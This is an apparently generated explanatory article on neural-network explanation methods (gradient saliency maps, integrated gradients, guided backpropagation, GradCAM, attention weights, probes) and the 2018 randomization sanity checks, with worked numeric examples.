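# Saliency maps, attention weights and probes as explanations of neural networks: how they were adopted, challenged and corrected

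## What saliency maps, attention weights and probes are, and what was claimed for them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. It is much harder to explain why the trained network gave a particular answer than to measure how often it is right, because a single weight among millions has no meaning of its own. Saliency maps, attention weights and probes, which seemed to offer such explanations, came into wide use between about 2014 and 2018.

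A saliency map is a picture that scores each input pixel (or word) by its supposed importance to the output. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1, one for each position in a text, that many language-processing networks compute as part of their normal operation. Researchers took them as a measure of how much each word mattered. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal numbers of an already trained network to test whether they contain information about a property such as part of speech. From 2018 on, controlled tests undercut the strongest claims for each of these tools.

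### A classifier and its gradient

Most of the networks concerned are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The photograph enters as a long list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), three per pixel for red, green and blue. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of m layers as

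f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ( … φ(W¹x + b¹) … ) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Here W¹ to Wᵐ are tables of weights, b¹ to bᵐ are lists of constants called biases, and φ is a function applied to each number separately. In the image networks of those years, φ was usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without φ, the whole stack would reduce to a single linear formula.

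Let S(x) be the score of one class, say "dog". The gradient of S with respect to the input is the list of derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which S changes when xᵢ alone changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in a single pass from the score back to the pixels. At each ReLU, the derivative passes back unchanged if the unit's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise, because small changes to a negative input leave the unit's output at zero.

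A network small enough to work out by hand has two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  S = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input (2, 1), the units are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so S = 3. Both units are on, and h₂ lowers the score. Near this input, S equals x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, so the gradient is (1, 3).

### Seven ways of drawing a saliency map

The plain gradient makes the simplest map. Each pixel's attribution, its importance score, is how strongly the class score reacts to a small change in that pixel:

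gradient: ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They wanted to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score. In a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, they took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For colour images, they used the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three channels.

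Besides pictures, they offered a competition entry as evidence. They used the maps with a colour-based segmentation program to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained without object positions. So the bright pixels often lie on the object, but an error rate for bounding boxes cannot show whether the network relied on the object or on something next to it.

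Even the linear case hides a difficulty. A weight measures sensitivity, and a pixel with a large weight but the value zero adds nothing to the score. The next method therefore scores a pixel by its value times the reaction of the class score to it:

gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

In the hand-worked network this gives (2, 3).

Both methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x, the only input, gets no credit for the rise. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, list gradient times input among the methods that can address this flattening, called saturation, but in this example it also gives 2 × 0 = 0.

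Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of anything to see, such as an all-black image. One moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient over the way, and multiplies by the distance that each input number has covered:

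integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. In the saturation example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the input's distance of 2 from the baseline gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output.

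The attributions of integrated gradients always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the gradients along the path give the rate at which the score changes, and summing that rate over the path gives the total change. Gradient times input does not always have this property. In the small network its attributions sum to 5, while the score rises by only 3 from the baseline (0, 0). The surplus of 2 comes from the bias of −1 inside h₁, since h₁ has a weight of 2 in S. For integrated gradients, h₁ is off during the first third of the path from (0, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 1); after that the gradient is (1, 3). The average gradient is therefore (1/3, 7/3), and multiplying it by the inputs gives attributions of 2/3 and 7/3, which sum to 3.

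For a linear model, the gradient equals w at every point of the path, so its average is w and the attributions are (x − x′) ⊙ w, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues print (x − x′) ⊙ w/2 because they integrate wα instead of w. Such an α appears if one differentiates with respect to x, the end of the path, rather than the point on the path. For a single input with w = 3, baseline 0 and x = 2, the score rises by 6, so the correct attribution is 6. The printed formula gives 3, which violates completeness. The error doesn't affect their argument, because halving every attribution leaves the picture looking the same.

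Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad: (1/N) · Σₖ E(x + gₖ), each gₖ being random noise from a normal distribution

E can be any of the other methods, such as the plain gradient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the name SmoothGrad covers two different quantities. Averaging the signed gradients estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the model, but averaging their absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. VarGrad, a close relative, takes the variance over the noisy copies instead of the average.

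Guided backpropagation interferes with the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed it from the "deconvolution" technique of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which projects the activity of one unit back into the space of images to show what excites it. The techniques differ in what happens at a ReLU. Let f be the unit's output on the forward pass and R the signal that comes back to it from above. Ordinary backpropagation lets R through where f is positive. Deconvolution lets R through where R itself is positive. Guided backpropagation demands both:

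guided backpropagation: Rˡ = 1[fˡ > 0] · 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] · Rˡ⁺¹

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and l is the layer number. The method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to exclude units that lower the activity they were visualising. They noted under a figure that the result is no longer a true gradient, and they claimed "sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions" than earlier methods gave. This modest claim takes up a small part of a paper mainly about whether image networks need pooling layers, which shrink the image between filters.

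In the small network the signal that reaches h₂ is −1. Guided backpropagation deletes it, only h₁ remains, and the result is (2, 2).

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad of the gradient, noise too small to switch a unit off | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 4 |

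Guided backpropagation alone assigns the two inputs equal importance, because it discards the unit through which x₁ also lowers the score. Wang and colleagues consider this a clear drawback because such a map cannot show evidence against a class.

GradCAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, starts from a different place. Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. The output of each filter is a grid of numbers, a feature map, and in the last such layer the grid is coarse. GradCAM works on these last feature maps A¹, A², … and leaves the pixels aside. Adebayo and colleagues write it in two steps:

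aₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

GradCAM: ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ)

The first line averages the gradient over the Z cells of a feature map, so that every map gets one weight. The second adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative cells to zero. Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they hold 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1, and a cell where they hold 0 and 5 gets −1, hence 0. The picture thus marks the regions where filters that raise the class score are active. It comes out as a soft blob, and Guided GradCAM adds fine detail by multiplying it with the guided backpropagation map:

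Guided GradCAM: GradCAM ⊙ guided backpropagation

A pixel lights up only if both maps mark it.

People wanted saliency maps to show which pixels determined a network's decision, which goes well beyond "sharper visualizations". Sundararajan and colleagues write of pixels "responsible for a certain label being picked", and they describe a doctor who learns from such a map which part of a scan led to the network's recommendation.

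### Attention weights

Many language-processing networks of the same years were recurrent: they take in a sentence one word after another and carry a running list of numbers along. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the usual arrangement. A recurrent encoder turns a text of T words into T hidden states h₁ to h_T, one for each position, each a list of m numbers. Their main encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions. Attention then merges the hidden states into one. First every position gets a score sₜ, which depends on its hidden state and on a query Q, for example the representation of a question about the text. Two formulas for the score are common:

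sₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)  or  sₜ = hₜ·Q / √m

In these formulas v, W₁ and W₂ are weights that training sets. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the shares serve to average the hidden states:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  h = Σₜ αₜhₜ

The αₜ are the attention weights. The last layer of the network receives only the average h and computes the prediction from it.

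In this example, a network that sorts reviews into positive and negative processes the sentence "the film was truly dreadful". The numbers below are made up, and each hidden state is reduced to a single number so that the average fits on one line.

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 | 0.1 |
| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.099 | 0.2 |
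| was | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 | 0.4 |
| truly | 1 | 2.72 | 0.099 | 0.5 |
| dreadful | 3 | 20.09 | 0.730 | 0.9 |

The weighted average is 0.036 × 0.1 + 0.099 × 0.2 + 0.036 × 0.4 + 0.099 × 0.5 + 0.730 × 0.9, or about 0.74. When each word is coloured by its weight, "dreadful" stands out, and a reader could easily conclude that the network classified the review as negative because of that word.

In the formula, an attention weight is only the share of one position's hidden state in an average. Treating it as the importance of the word at that position is an assumption, because a BiLSTM mixes information from the whole sentence into every hidden state before attention begins. The weight of 0.730 belongs to the fifth hidden state, and the state at "was" may already contain a good deal of information about "dreadful".

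Researchers often treated attention weights as explanations of a model's output. Jain and Wallace quote Jiwei Li and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They also list half a dozen other papers with similar claims and admit that one of them had presented attention in the same way. It seems to them that such claims were less common in machine translation, where attention is perhaps used most. As far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated whether heavily weighted words are responsible for the output.

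### Probes

Saliency maps and attention weights concern one prediction at a time. Probes concern what a network has inside it in general. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the formal definition. There is an original model f, which someone has already trained on some task, for instance to judge the sentiment of sentences. For an input x its layer l computes a list of numbers, the representation fₗ(x). The researcher now takes a second set of data in which every word carries a label z for the property of interest, such as noun, verb or adjective. The sentences go through f, and the researcher stores the representations. A new classifier g, the probe, learns to predict z from fₗ(x) alone. In the simplest case it is linear:

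g(fₗ(x)) = softmax(U·fₗ(x) + c)

Training adjusts only U and c and leaves the original network frozen, so any information the probe finds was already in the network. The result is the probe's accuracy on words it was not trained on. Belinkov notes that one can also view this accuracy as an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The accuracy depends on the model and its training data, and also on the choice of probe and probing data.

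The earliest such studies he names, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues in 2015, probed word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for single words. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight probed a translation network that had no built-in grammar and asked, "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?" Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks that year.

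Probes were supposed to reveal what information a network had learned. Belinkov lists several interpretations of high probe accuracy, some stronger than others. Some authors took it as a sign of the quality of the representations, others as proof that they contain the information in readable form. In 2018, Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues went further and used probes to find out how a network does its task. They preferred linear probes because a complex one might infer features that the network itself never uses. They took low accuracy to suggest that the information is absent, whereas Yossi Adi and colleagues had taken it in 2017 to suggest that the information is either absent or not encoded in a useful way. Early researchers largely assumed that a network uses the information a probe can find in it.

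### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing ground truth

All the claims so far are about the computation inside the network. An explanation can misrepresent that computation and still convince everyone who sees it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made two existing terms for this distinction standard in research on language models. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Their plainest example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. Its explanations will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to what the classifier did. The worst case they can think of is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible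 but unfaithful reason for it.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with it will soon make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, even though every explanation is false by design.

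Explanations are hard to check because there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with, and people cannot supply one. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Human labels for the "important" words or pixels record how a person would solve the task, and a network may solve it differently. Every number in a network can be inspected, but reading through billions of multiplications does not by itself show which input mattered.

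One way to test an attribution method is to delete the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected this test because a photograph with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Checking whether the attributions fall on the object is also inconclusive, since a network may rightly use the surroundings. In one of their images, the leaf under a butterfly receives some of the attribution. No empirical test they could think of separated the effects of damaged data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method, so they argued from axioms such as completeness instead.

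Axioms narrow the choice of attribution method but don't settle it. Wang and colleagues point out that a prediction is one number while an attribution has one number for each input, so infinitely many attributions add up to the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey show that attributions can disagree even for a model as simple as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. At the input (1, 1), integrated gradients credits each input with ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but credits x₁ with 0 and x₂ with 1 if the baseline is (1, 0). Neither result is a mistake, because they explain changes from different baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues show that methods can also disagree when the baseline is the same. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results,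 gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective", and Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed.

That conclusion is right about methods that measure different things, but it should not be used to defend every map. A map may measure nothing about the network, and no choice of baseline would fix that.

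Without a ground truth, researchers test for properties that a faithful explanation ought to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind such tests, none of which they fully endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

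Each of these can be refuted by a counter-example, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail eventually, because an explanation simplifies the computation and so must deviate from it somewhere. They prefer to assess faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees. But assessing degrees of faithfulness still requires a way to measure it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures are still proxies with different assumptions, and conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models.

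In a few cases, researchers know part of the right answer in advance. For example, replacing all of a network's weights with random numbers erases whatever it had learned. The resulting network is a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism researchers are looking for, so a method that seems to detect the mechanism there is giving a false result.

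## Guided backpropagation and the randomization tests of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea at Google Brain and presented them in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They applied the tests to the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, GradCAM, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed as the network lost what it had learned.

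### What an unchanged map rules out

Every explanation method has what Adebayo and colleagues call invariances, changes to the model or the data that leave the method's output unchanged. Many are harmless. For example, adding 10 to a class score for every image does not change the gradient. Other invariances make a method unsuitable for a particular task. Someone debugging a network needs a map that depends on its weights, because the weights hold whatever the network has learned, including its mistakes. A map that stays the same when the weights change cannot help with debugging, even if it clearly outlines the object in the image.

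The parameter randomization test compares a method's map for a trained network with its map for the same network with random numbers in place of some or all of the weights. The data randomization test compares the map for a network trained on true labels with the map for one trained on shuffled labels. For example, if the explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain the relation between scans and diagnoses.

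The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. With weights 3 and 1 the map is (3, 1), and with random weights −2 and 5 it is (−2, 5), so the gradient passes the randomization test. A method that used only the input values would return the same map both times and fail.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Real maps have thousands of pixels and never match exactly, so the tests need a measure of similarity. The group's first choice caused problems. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper from earlier that year, reported that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and numerically. The group measured similarity by Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over 200 images. This measure ranks the pixels in each map by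 attribution and checks whether two maps put them in the same order. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The group chose it because a map is mainly useful for ranking the parts of the input. But they took absolute values before ranking, so an attribution of −4 counted the same as one of +4.

A made-up example with five pixels shows how much this matters. The attributions of pixels B, C and D change sign between the trained and the randomized network, but every magnitude stays the same. The lowest value has rank 1.

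| Pixel | Trained network | Rank | Randomized network | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | −4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 9 |
| D | −2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For n pixels without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. Without the signs, both maps are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so S is 0 and the correlation is 1. A picture that shows only magnitudes would be identical for the two networks, even though B, C and D each raise the score in one network and lower it in the other.

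Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that this had happened with integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomized network dropped to 0.0. They also found a second cause of the high correlations. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros alone push the rank correlation of the absolute values close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, it fell to about 0.4.

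Even a correlation of 0.4 can arise without any learning, because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input. Sundararajan and Taly found that two lists of random numbers, each multiplied by the same image of a digit, correlate at 0.424 on average. They argued that the workshop paper had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy, but did not claim to have shown that the methods are trustworthy.

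For the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. They computed the rank correlation with and without absolute values, and for ImageNet photographs they added two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures through small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and scores how well their brightness, contrast and pattern agree. The histogram of gradients (HOG) records the directions in which brightness changes within cells of 16 by 16 pixels, so its gradients are of brightness across the picture, not of the class score. They correlated these records for the two maps. They also drew each map twice, once with absolute values and once with different colours for positive and negative attributions.

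They compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise to find out what a low value looks like. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero, so high values are not an accident of the measures. But noise is a lenient baseline for methods that multiply by the image, because two such maps share the image itself, which alone can raise a correlation to 0.424.

### Replacing the weights block by block

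The largest network in the parameter test was Inception v3, a widely distributed ImageNet classifier whose five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 93.9% of test images. Adebayo and colleagues divided it into 17 parts: the layer that computes the class scores, eleven blocks that each combine filters of several sizes, and the five ordinary convolutional layers closest to the input image.

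They first computed each method's map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, with the network intact. Then they replaced the values in the top block, which produces the class scores, with random draws from a normal distribution and computed the maps again. They left those random values in place, randomized the next block, and continued down to the layer that receives the pixels, comparing the new maps with the original ones at each step. After 17 steps nothing learned remained, because they had replaced the biases and the network's internal normalization constants along with the weights. Random draws from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

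The damage accumulates in this cascade, so a change at the tenth step could come from the tenth block or from the nine above it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran a separate series in which they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They also ran the tests on two smaller kinds of network, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. For these they used MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. The convolutional network classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly, and the multilayer perceptron 98.7%.

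The plain gradient passed because its map changed as the random weights spread downwards, and the paper reports the same for GradCAM. GradCAM's result is less clear, though. By SSIM, one of the paper's similarity measures, its scores on Inception v3 stayed at the top of the range, together with those of the two methods that failed, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. SSIM may overstate how similar GradCAM's maps remained, since it gives the maximum score to two windows that are both blank, and GradCAM sets many cells to zero.

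For guided backpropagation, Adebayo and colleagues reported no change in any network or dataset, no matter how much of the network they randomized. The maps also barely changed when they randomized single layers. In one test, they used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones. They computed the guided backpropagation map for one X-ray, replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. The two maps are almost indistinguishable, so a doctor who saw only one could not tell whether it came from the trained network or the randomized one.

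The words "no change" were too strong, however. Adebayo and colleagues later published an erratum on the web page for their code, saying that guided backpropagation is not completely invariant. The map does not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower ones distorts it. The visibility of the distortion must vary, since the bone X-ray looked the same even with every weight replaced. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the stronger claim that the map stays similar throughout the cascade.

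The correction changes the exact claim, but it does little to restore the method's main use, which is to explain why a network chose a particular class. In image networks, the lower layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share, and the higher layers combine these into a score for each class. A map that does not depend on the higher layers cannot show why the network chose "junco" over another bird.

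The evidence that Guided GradCAM fails is weaker. A reviewer who read the paper by Adebayo and colleagues before publication noticed that its Guided GradCAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. Guided GradCAM is the product of the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it should be zero wherever either of them is zero. In one example, the GradCAM map was zero in the top left corner, but the Guided GradCAM map was not. Adebayo and colleagues kept the finding of "no change" in the published version. If GradCAM changes under randomization, its product with an unchanging map should change too, at least in which regions are highlighted.

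### Integrated gradients: a familiar picture with the wrong signs

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The bird was still visible in both maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of the absolute values all showed that the maps still resembled the originals. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, as in the five-pixel example. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the cascade for integrated gradients on an Inception network and also reported a rank correlation near zero from the last layer onwards.

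On Inception v3, the signed curves of integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincide, so by that measure all three depend equally on the learned weights. They differ in how their maps look to a person. The gradient of a random network looks like noise, whereas integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply that noise by the photograph, so the bird remains visible.

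Whether integrated gradients passed therefore depends on whether the explanation is the list of numbers or the picture drawn from them. Sundararajan and Taly argued that it is the numbers. When they coloured positive and negative attributions separately, parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as they randomized the network, and the strokes broke up. The sum of the attributions also shrank towards zero, as completeness requires when a randomized network no longer gives the right digit a high score. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, which hides this sum. They acknowledged the loss in a footnote and replied that such a property does not affect how people perceive a map.

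Both points are sound. A program that processes signed attributions can detect that the network has changed, but a person looking at the usual greyscale picture probably can't. Sundararajan and Taly themselves agreed that attributions need more careful visualizations, because people look at the images rather than the numbers.

### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an extreme case, since nobody would deploy one. The data randomization test uses a network that has been trained but has not learned what its user thinks it has. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that one picture of a 3 might be labeled 7 and another 0, and trained the network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that deep networks can fit shuffled labels. Because the shape of a digit no longer predicts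 its label, the network has to memorize individual images. It labels only about 10% of test images correctly, the same as guessing among ten classes.

A second network of the same design was trained on the true labels. The test compared the two networks' maps for the same images. If a map depends on the relation between images and labels, the two networks' maps should differ. The test covered only MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

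The gradient and its SmoothGrad variant changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation gave a visibly different map this time, but for an image of a 0, it still assigned positive attributions to most of the digit. A person who expects the network to use the digit's shape would find that map convincing, although the network had memorized its training images and could not recognize a 0.

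As in the parameter test, many attributions from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed sign, but the digit remained plainly visible. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the zeros of the black background keep the outline intact whatever the network computes, but something similar happened with images of clothing. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) contains an independent example, in which the gradient times input map of a different network that had learned digits with random labels still shows a clear 3.

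This test is harder to interpret than the parameter test. Another reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize that image, so a faithful map could look similar for both networks. The reviewer still agreed that one would hope to see a difference. An unchanged map is therefore a reason to suspect that the map is unfaithful, but it is much closer to proof in the parameter test, where all learned features are gone by the end.

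### The comparison with an edge detector

If a saliency map does not come from what the network has learned, it must come from the image and the network's architecture. To show what the image alone can produce, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no training data or classes. For photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier, the edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. As measured by SSIM, guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps, and their maps had also changed least under randomization.

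They also multiplied a photograph by the output of the edge detector to black out everything except the edges. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced maps of this edge-only photograph that looked much like their maps of the full one. Consistent with this, Weili Nie and colleagues had found by mathematical analysis in the same year that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image.

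The likeness to an edge detector would prove little on its own. Two reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues objected, in different ways, that image networks do process edges, so a faithful map may well contain them. One added that the remaining differences between a map and an edge picture might be exactly the part that reflects the model. The objection applies to the pictures alone but not to the randomization results, because a map that owed its edges to the trained network would lose them when the learned weights were randomized.

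The comparison does show how easily a viewer can misread a saliency map. An edge detector applied to a photograph of a bird mostly highlights the bird, which is the region a person would call relevant to the answer "junco". Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which a viewer who already knows the answer takes the outline as the network's reason for it. On this evidence, they consider it reasonable to interpret some saliency methods as image processing, similar to edge detection, segmentation or noise removal.

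### What the authors concluded

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the randomization tests are inadequate for any task that depends on the model or the training data, such as debugging, finding outliers in the data, or explaining the relation a network has learned between inputs and outputs. They also concluded that looking at the maps is not enough to choose a method, because methods that do not respond to the model can still produce compelling pictures.

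The randomization tests left open one use for maps that are independent of the learned weights, because such maps may still reflect the network's architecture, that is, how its layers are arranged. Architecture alone can make a network's outputs informative. Earlier experiments had found that the outputs of networks with random weights already work quite well as inputs to a simple classifier. Such a map could be useful to someone who only needs information about the architecture, but that is rarely enough for people who want to know why a network made a decision.

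The tests establish much less about the methods that pass than about those that fail, because a map can change whenever the weights change and still misrepresent what the weights do. The reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' paper saw this from the start; one wrote that the tests cannot identify really good explanations, "only bad ones". Another wanted a list of recommended methods. The published paper states which methods passed and which failed, but it does not claim that the gradient or GradCAM is faithful.

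*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) closes by describing its work as guidance for researchers and a step towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Its summary of results is harsher, calling the failing methods "incapable" of supporting tasks that require faithful explanations. The milder wording is safer, partly because of the later erratum and partly because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passes on the tasks specially built for that paper.

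## Why some saliency maps trace the image whatever the network has learned

In the randomization tests, the outline of a bird or a digit stayed visible in some maps after every learned weight had been randomized. Four mechanisms explain this, and they affect different methods. ReLU units switch on and off along edges in the image, so even a random filter can mark those edges. Guided backpropagation partly rebuilds the image from the network's filters. Some other backward rules lose the information from the upper layers before reaching the input. Methods that multiply by the input put the image into the map directly.

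### Edges from a single random filter

Adebayo and colleagues derived the first mechanism for a very small network. It slides one 3 by 3 filter w over a grey image x, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Each position of the filter is one unit. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit at row i and column j is on, and 0 if it is off. A pixel away from the border lies under the filter in nine positions and meets a different weight in each, so the gradient is

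∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m running from −1 to 1

The gradient at a pixel depends on the pixel's brightness only through the on-off states of the nine units around it, so a given filter can produce at most 2⁹ = 512 different gradient values. In an evenly lit region, all nine units receive the same input and share one state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the states can differ, which changes the gradient.

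A single row of pixels can show this. The row is bright (5) on one side and dark (1) on the other, and these values continue beyond the edges of the table. Each unit takes its own pixel, adds twice the pixel on its right and subtracts twice the pixel on its left.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the unit | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 |
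| State of the unit | on | on | off | off | on | on |
| Gradient at the pixel | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat regions and differs from 1 only near the edge. Raising the bright pixels from 5 to 50 would not change the last row. The filter has learned nothing, but it needs weights of both signs, because a filter with only positive weights would keep every unit on for this row and the map would be flat. This filter also misses an edge that runs from dark to bright.

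Adebayo and colleagues found that the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all behave like edge detectors on this network. They suggested only that "perhaps" something similar holds for stacked layers. But the gradient map of a deep random network looks like noise, so this can't be the full explanation. The maps differ because summing the units sends each one the same signal, 1, during backpropagation, whereas an ordinary top layer multiplies each unit's signal by its own weight. When those weights are random, about half are negative, and the resulting noise hides the edges.

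### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

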